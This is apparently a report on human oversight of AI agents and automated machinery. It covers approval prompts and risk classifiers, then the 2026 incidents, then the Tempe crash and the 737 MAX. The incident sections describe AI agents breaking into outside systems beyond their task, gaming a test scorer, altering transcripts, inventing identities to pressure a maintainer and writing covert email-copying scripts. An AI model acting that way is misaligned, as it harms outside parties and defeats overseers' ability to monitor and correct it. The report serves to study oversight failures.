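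A harmless-looking action can also complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice records into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send email, and the report has an ordinary file name. The request is wrong only because the agent put the full records into the report several steps earlier.

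One answer is to give reviewers better information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a version that stated the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between the last two results could be due to chance.

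The summary took longer to read, so the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, Guard B's 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours to review. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in several hundred.

Users can also review the agent's plan before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, so they seem to read plans properly. A plan is easier to judge because it covers the whole job in ordinary language. But users may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. Approving a plan also doesn't force the agent to follow it. Yue had made clear that the agent should only offer suggestions, but it still deleted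 her messages.

Automatic risk classifiers replace most human approvals with a check by another AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that lets simple actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, the classifier makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

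In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If both rates applied to the example with 1,000 actions, the classifier would stop about four of the five harmful actions and block about four harmless ones, a better result than either guard's.

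In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work might or might not cover deleting part of it. A human reviewer who had given the instruction would usually know whether it did.

The classifier did much better than people in the August experiment, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% of those with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other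 ways.

Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who comments on AI tools, agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks each action, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

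A classifier also gives people another AI system to supervise. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to verify the oversight (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). A company can test its classifier with known dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, but it has to repeat the tests as the agents change.

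Reversible actions reduce the need to get every decision right in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command changed and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and repaired it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Yan similarly suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an individual action.

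Someone still has to review the changes at the end, and a tired user can accept a long list as carelessly as she would approve a single request. Restoring files also can't undo effects outside the file system. About 17% of the harms in Zhong and colleagues' reports were leaks of passwords and other secrets, which nobody can take back. Their system therefore asks permission before an agent opens sensitive files. The charity's treasurer could restore a deleted receipt a week later, but if the agent had already emailed the wrong totals to her donors, she could only send a correction.

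## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about oversight?

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then disclosed that agents had also acted on outside systems during their own tests. In November, OpenAI reported a smaller incident involving email.

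OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed record and gives the times of many events to the minute. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, compares the first three cases. Hindustan Times described the fourth.

| Case | Setting | Oversight in place | Who noticed, and when | How it ended | What nobody could undo |
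|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Testing | Network limits, security alerts, on-call staff | Hugging Face, two to five days after the agents got in; OpenAI, after eight days | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI stopped the test runs | Agents had copied private code and data |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Testing | A test environment meant to be offline | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest breach | The runs had apparently finished before anyone noticed | One model deleted records; another's software ran on 15 outside systems |
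| AISI's test runs | Testing, with internet access | Checks that picked up unusual data transfers | AISI, on 28 July, and an outside programmer; start time unclear | AISI isolated the machines within an hour; the programmer refused the code | No known harm |
| OpenAI's email scripts | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, within a few weeks | The agent never ran the scripts | Nothing |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

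OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using them for dangerous cyber work. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but they reached the internet and set up an improvised message board.

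Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, including using information held by Hugging Face.

OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour three times before the attack:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission.
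- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July.** After agents overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

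Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident hadn't known about the message board or understood its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI as a company had the information, time and means to prevent the attack, but the people who had the information didn't always have the authority to act on it.

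Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent got hold of the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and was rewarded for completing the task.

### When did the attack happen, and how long did it take to notice?

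Accounts of the attack give different dates because they start at different points. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' work elsewhere before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, which agrees with Hugging Face's figure of roughly two and a half days inside.

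In OpenAI's timeline, the first message on the board came on 12 May, from an agent in a training run that needed a missing file. The timeline doesn't support the Institute for Security and Technology's statement that agents were collaborating on the hack in early May.

The detection delay also depends on where the count begins. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July.

| Starting point | Time until the alert of 19 July |
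|---|---|
| First message on the agents' board, 12 May | 68 days |
| First confirmed internet access through the internal service, 26 May | 54 days |
| Alert that didn't stop the run, 27 June | 22 days |
| Internet access after the repairs, 8 July | 11½ days |
| First exposure of Hugging Face's production secrets, 11 July | 8 days |

By the fairest measure, OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, but this slightly understates the delay. The alert concerned agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI didn't connect it to Hugging Face until the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, on 17 July, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data.

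Hugging Face noticed sooner, between about two and five days after the agents got in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the agents had got in early on the Saturday before. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had picked out the signs of an attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have caused some of the delay.

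The agents needed much less time than either company. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

### Stopping the agents

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The response time might still be respectable for an ambiguous warning at a weekend.

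Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version it had since found. Nothing suggests that this version was causing harm, but the overseers had wrongly thought the shutdown was complete.

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it tried to investigate, the safeguards on commercial AI models unexpectedly blocked its requests to analyse the attack logs because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

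Agents had downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data into public repositories, and neither company could undo the copying. The damage to customers appears to have been limited. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

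OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On 27 June, uncertainty about an alert had made the run more likely to continue.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of this attack, so how well it detects these agents is weak evidence that it would recognise a new kind of failure.

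### What the outside investigators found

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor could have found many signs of it if one had been reading that reasoning.

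The agents attacked mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had the expected answers but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The attack did not improve their scores.

The most troubling finding for oversight is that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, and according to both reports, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Even so, investigators need some records that agents cannot change.

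Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report leaves out nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted the omission. They didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so readers still have to rely on OpenAI's account of that.

### Breaches that Anthropic found by review

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. About one run in 23,500 was affected, which is too few for a person reading transcripts one by one to find reliably.

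An outside company ran the test environment, and the prompts told these models that it was a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection live, so the models hadn't broken out of anything. Anthropic called the mistake a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner.

In one run, the model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The model's earlier reasoning included the statement that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, followed by the conclusion that the environment was staged. An overseer who read that passage in time could have checked whether the internet connection was real.

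Another model, Opus 4.7, reached a real business whose name was similar to its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, according to Hindustan Times, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

Anthropic's review was thorough and helped the company find failures it might otherwise have missed. But Anthropic began the review only after another company's agents had made the news.

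### How AISI contained its agents

In August, AISI reported that its agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology reports 17 unsanctioned actions, while Hindustan Times reports 19. Both attribute two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5.

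Eurasia Review reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. That hour is the time from detection to containment, for which OpenAI's nearest equivalent is five and a half hours, not eight days. It is unclear how long AISI's agents had been misbehaving before anyone noticed.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code.

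This is a good example of a human in the loop doing the job well. The maintainer could read the code, which would have no effect unless they accepted it. They were also reviewing one unusual request rather than hundreds of routine ones. But the maintainer worked on an outside project and had no role in AISI's test, so AISI was fortunate that its agent had chosen a project with a careful maintainer.

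### The October and November disclosures

On 9 October, Anthropic described more unintended actions by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. According to Eurasia Review, Anthropic said these had minimal real-world impact, but several had happened during regular use of agents, not in tests. The company acknowledged that training models to behave well isn't yet enough on its own.

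On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context (the text a model can take into account), but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training that taught models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it isn't sure. The case resembles the deletion of Summer Yue's email only in that both followed a change to the agent's context.

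Such reports may be increasing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But the later period included the publicity about Hugging Face, so people may have been quicker to report incidents.

### How serious were the incidents?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels adapted from the way intelligence agencies track threats. It also lists seven kinds of warning sign, including deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without authorisation.

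| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated real-world incidents, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign |
| 3 | Several real-world incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
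| 5 | Basic failure of control, with corrections that don't work and large-scale harm |

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases at Level 2. The cases had begun as tests but went beyond Level 1 because the agents acted on real systems. All three involved unauthorised access to resources.

Level 2 now looks a little low, and Level 3 seems the best fit. Models from two developers had behaved in similar ways in several tests, which seems closer to the consistent pattern of Level 3, and Anthropic has since disclosed more cases. The AISI case also showed three warning signs at once, which is one of the marks of Level 4, but the incidents weren't widespread and AISI found no resulting harm.

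The scale mainly measures how common and varied the incidents are. Only Level 5 directly concerns whether people can still correct the system, which is the main point commentators disagree on.

Stuart Russell, who counts the break-in as a significant loss of control, told an audience in November that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI's record largely supports him. Responders had to rebuild a group of machines and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The break-in clearly qualifies as a loss of control on the wider definitions of the term. Russell also suggested that the same thing could easily happen in financial markets, but this is a forecast.

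Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Whether it is the last depends on how later models behave, which no one can tell from the attack alone.

The opinion article in Eurasia Review places recent disclosures on the "lower rungs" of a ladder of failures. Its main examples are the AISI case and Anthropic's October report, which fit that description. But it also proposes that operational control has failed if people can't contain unauthorised actions in the time available. By that standard, OpenAI's control failed in July, because the agents had finished at Hugging Face almost six days before OpenAI's alert.

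People eventually contained every attack, but that offers only limited reassurance. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a similar intrusion could have done more damage at an organisation with weaker defences.

### Did people simply fail to supervise the agents?

A post on the security blog WeLiveSecurity blames people for the Hugging Face attack. It says that staff failed to set proper boundaries, forgot to supply a file that an early task required, and allowed agents with different tasks to cooperate. The last claim is wrong, at least about what OpenAI intended, since the agents were meant to work alone. But OpenAI did let a run continue after an alert, and Anthropic's test environment had a connection it shouldn't have had.

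Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "normal technology" argument relied on companies adopting sensible safeguards. According to the Indian Express, they now accept that companies have implemented basic controls less well than they expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still don't think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were pursuing tasks people had given them and people could intervene. They want companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, including during testing.

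This is a reasonable revision, but it weakens the earlier argument, because the companies involved are among the best-resourced AI developers. The point about intervention is also stronger for AISI, which acted within an hour of noticing a problem, than for Anthropic, which learned of its first breach months after it happened.

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, warns that companies can use the language of autonomy to avoid blame. She says they describe a system as surprising and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, but call it a tool that someone misused when the harm is mundane. Treating an agent's behaviour as a loss of control doesn't have to excuse its developer, though, because a company can be responsible for failing to keep its agent under control.

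### Were these cases of deployment without oversight?

Most of the agent incidents of 2026 began in tests rather than in deployment. These include the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Only some of the actions in Anthropic's October report occurred during regular use.

The phrase "without oversight" is partly right. OpenAI had network controls, a monitoring tool and staff who investigated its alerts, but these didn't provide effective oversight. The July attack is therefore evidence against the claim only if having supervisors is enough to qualify as oversight.

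Defenders of the claim can reply that the developers had left out safeguards they knew how to use. In all of the first three cases, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce how often a model attacks outside infrastructure in this test by more than 99%. A second AI model that checks risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI re-examined.

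These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they make the reply fairly persuasive. Although testing a model's full hacking ability requires turning off the filters that block hacking, OpenAI could still have measured that ability with a monitor that had the power to pause the test.

By December, companies had moved quickly to tighten their test environments. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. The delays in these cases support that view. It took days or months for someone to understand the problem, and containment usually took only hours after that.

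Whether a model is being tested or deployed also affects who must be told about an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the duty begins only when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never placed its research model on the market, so the duty may not cover the model that did most of the damage.

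## What changes when a system reads sensors and commands machinery?

Software agents mostly damage files and accounts, which people can often restore from a copy. A machine heats, moves or cuts things, and can injure a person permanently. An AI system that directs a machine also responds to sensor readings, so it can act when nobody has asked it for anything.

### The control loop

Engineers describe such a system as a control loop. In an automatic greenhouse, for example, the loop has four parts.

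1. **Sensor.** A thermometer measures the air temperature every ten seconds.
2. **Controller.** A program compares the reading with a target and chooses a command. The program might be three lines of code or a large AI model.
3. **Actuator.** A motor opens or closes the roof vents.
4. **Physical process.** The air warms or cools, which changes the next reading.

The grower supervises "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", meaning that the system acts without her approving each command. Commands can come every ten seconds, so approving them all would take up her whole working day. She can still change the target, work the vents by hand or cut the power, and she monitors the greenhouse by walking in or checking an app on her phone.

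Supervising the greenhouse differs from supervising a chatbot in three ways:

- **Sensor readings trigger the action.** A chatbot's user knows when it is working because she has just typed something. The vents may open at four in the morning because a reading changed.
- **Nobody reads the output before it takes effect.** This is already true of many software agents, but a bank can hold a payment for a day or two. A motor turns as soon as it receives the command.
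- **Some effects are permanent.** If the vents stay open on a frosty night, closing them at breakfast won't revive the seedlings.

Many machine errors are still harmless. For example, a conveyor belt that runs backwards for a minute can be switched back. A supervisor therefore needs to know which commands could do permanent harm, and how soon.

### How much time does a supervisor need?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she meets this condition:

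*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time until harm*

Suppose the seedlings can survive an hour of frost. The grower's phone wakes her after 5 minutes, and she takes another 5 to check that the alarm is real. She drives for 20 minutes and closes the vents, and the air takes 20 minutes to warm. The total is 50 minutes, so the seedlings live. If she sleeps through the first 15 minutes of the alarm, the total rises to 65 minutes and they die.

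The last 20 minutes are easy to overlook because the grower has already acted by then. Reacting more quickly would not make the air warm any faster.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A vehicle operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to supervise. She could take control at any time by steering, braking or accelerating.

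The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and its inward-facing camera to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says the car approached at 45 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
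|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
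| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

Uber's driving system detected the pedestrian early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

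Uber had added the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the system gave her no alert when the delay began.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. A driver coming out of the bend before the crash site might not have noticed the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but would probably have seen her at 3.9 seconds, when the road straightened. After subtracting the stopping time, the NTSB estimated that a driver had about 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking.

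This estimate is slightly cautious, because a braking car takes longer to reach a given spot than one that keeps its speed. By the NTSB's braking figures, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 miles per hour, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. Even by this more generous calculation, an operator who looked up one second before impact was too late.

Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same section of road, and nothing had gone wrong. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Psychologists would expect this loss of vigilance when failures are rare, although she also had a distraction that few of their subjects had.

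The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it had good reason to suspect a wider problem.

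Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the rest. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, a standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

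The Tempe crash is strong evidence that assigning a supervisor is not enough to keep control. The car was still in testing, and its supervisor had a clear view, a brake pedal and full authority to use it. She would have had enough time to brake if she had already been watching the road.

### When the supervisor depends on the same sensors

The operator in Tempe could have looked through the windscreen and seen what the driving system had failed to identify. Many supervisors have no independent view like this. If a greenhouse thermometer sticks at 20°C as the air gets colder, the controller leaves the vents open and the grower's phone also shows 20°C. She has the time and means to save her seedlings, but her phone gives her no reason to act because its reading comes from the same broken thermometer.

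Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner show how serious this problem can be. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and was not AI. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS issued another command five seconds later.

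On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on preliminary accident reports, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but not fully towards the end. All 189 people on board died.

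The faulty sensor also caused several apparent problems in the cockpit. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, apparently because he no longer knew which cockpit readings to trust.

Another crew had handled the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several automatic commands, they noticed that something was repeatedly pushing the nose down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. Trained people could recover from this failure, but they had to recognise it among the other warnings.

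Indonesian investigators also concluded in their final report that maintenance staff had calibrated the sensor wrongly and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights, DW reported. They listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's decision to make MCAS depend on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). A second sensor would have let the software detect a disagreement, although two sensors alone can't show which one is right.

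The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. This time, the faulty sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But stopping MCAS didn't return the stabiliser to its normal position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser. The data suggest someone later switched the stabiliser's motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

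### How quickly did the regulator expect pilots to react?

In its safety assessment, Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted command and correct it immediately. The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the aircraft, says federal guidelines allow four seconds for this response. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives three seconds.

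In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem, a result he called "catastrophic". Boeing still concluded that pilots could react within four seconds, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category. Boeing did not tell the FAA about these early trials, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

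Boeing's simulator tests also made the problem easier to recognise than it would be in flight. According to the NTSB, the testers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't have a shaking control column or conflicting speeds to interpret as well. The tests gave a reasonable idea of how pilots respond to one clear fault, but the pilots on the accident flights first had to work out what the fault was.

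A more realistic reaction time would have improved the assessment but might not have been enough. The Lion Air crew had about eight minutes after the first command, and they countered nearly all of them promptly. But they also needed to work out why the commands kept coming, and each correction gave them only another five seconds. When a controller can repeat a dangerous command, operators need enough time to find the cause as well as to counter each command.

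### Looking for unsafe commands in advance

Safety engineers use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such problems before an accident. Barrett and colleagues explain that STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Engineers set limits on a system, and control is lost when the system goes outside them. This can happen even if every part works as intended. Uber's driving system, for instance, reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash.

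Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe the method in four steps.

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and list the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends each command and receives feedback about its effect.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing, or harmful in the circumstances. It could come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it could last for the wrong length of time.
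4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or prevent a good command from having its intended effect.

The third step describes both cases well. In Tempe, the car never braked hard and gave its alert too late. On the 737 MAX, MCAS issued a command that was harmful in the circumstances. The fourth step would also cover the Ethiopian Airlines flight, where the pilots apparently gave the right command but the aircraft remained difficult to control.

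Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. They relied on public documents, so they could not confirm how often the problems they found occur in practice. Four of their eight hazards are worth comparing with the two cases, although they were not written with vehicles or aircraft in mind.

| Hazard | Tempe | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The system operates faster than people can detect problems and intervene | The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | A new command could come five seconds after each correction |
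| The task goes beyond what the developer has validated | The design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Boeing's simulator tests left out the faulty sensor and its warnings |
| Automated components filter critical information before people receive it | Poor fit: the operator could see the road herself | Partial fit: the same bad sensor triggered MCAS and misleading warnings |
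| Dependencies prevent a safe shutdown | Poor fit: the operator could take over immediately | Stopping MCAS also disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser |

Because of the first hazard, companies can't simply apply software oversight methods to machines. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after the coding agent finishes it. That may be soon enough if the code is still waiting for approval, but a car going 45 miles per hour travels more than 22 miles in that time.

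Their remedy is to slow the system down or hold back its output until the overseers can keep up. Slowing a car gives the driver longer to react and reduces the distance the car needs to stop. Uber limited its cars to 25 miles per hour when it resumed testing in December 2018. With the braking force from the Tempe calculation, a driver who sees someone 243 feet ahead has about 6 seconds to start braking at 25 miles per hour, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44. An aircraft can't slow down as freely because it needs speed to stay in the air.

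### How far do AI models direct machines?

In an opinion article republished by Bangor University, the neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry says he worried little about AI while he thought of it as an adviser, but became concerned about systems that carry out their own decisions. He notes that AI already drives cars and flies military aircraft. In one of his scenarios, an AI system interferes with the sensors on food farms so gradually that nobody notices the crops are doomed. The article offers no evidence about how likely this is, and Thierry accepts that such disasters depend largely on people deciding to give AI control.

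People have already handed over a good deal of driving to automated systems. In 2019, the NTSB wrote that every production vehicle on public roads still needed a driver to monitor it or take over. Waymo has since carried passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, using a system built only for driving.

General-purpose models have also begun to direct robots. In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced two models based on Gemini, the model behind its chatbot. Gemini Robotics turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into robot movements. Gemini Robotics-ER interprets the scene and plans the task, and developers can connect it to a robot's existing controllers.

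If a model writes a plan such as "pick up the pan, then put it in the sink", a supervisor can read it before the robot moves. When a model produces the movements directly, she has no convenient way to approve them beforehand. She can only watch the robot and be ready to stop it, so the time condition applies to every movement.

One way to reduce this burden is to have the model recognise dangerous actions itself. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on descriptions and images of risky situations, some based on hospital injury reports. When given written rules to follow, the models agreed with human judgements at most 84.3% of the time.

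That leaves disagreement in roughly one case in six, which is far too many for a robot that works unsupervised around children. This isn't an accident rate, though, because the test measured the models' judgements rather than injuries caused by working robots, and some of the disagreements may have been excessive caution. Models have also improved since 2025. Even a high score would not show that a robot would notice danger in time through its own cameras in a badly lit kitchen.

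### "Machines are narrow, tested and regulated"

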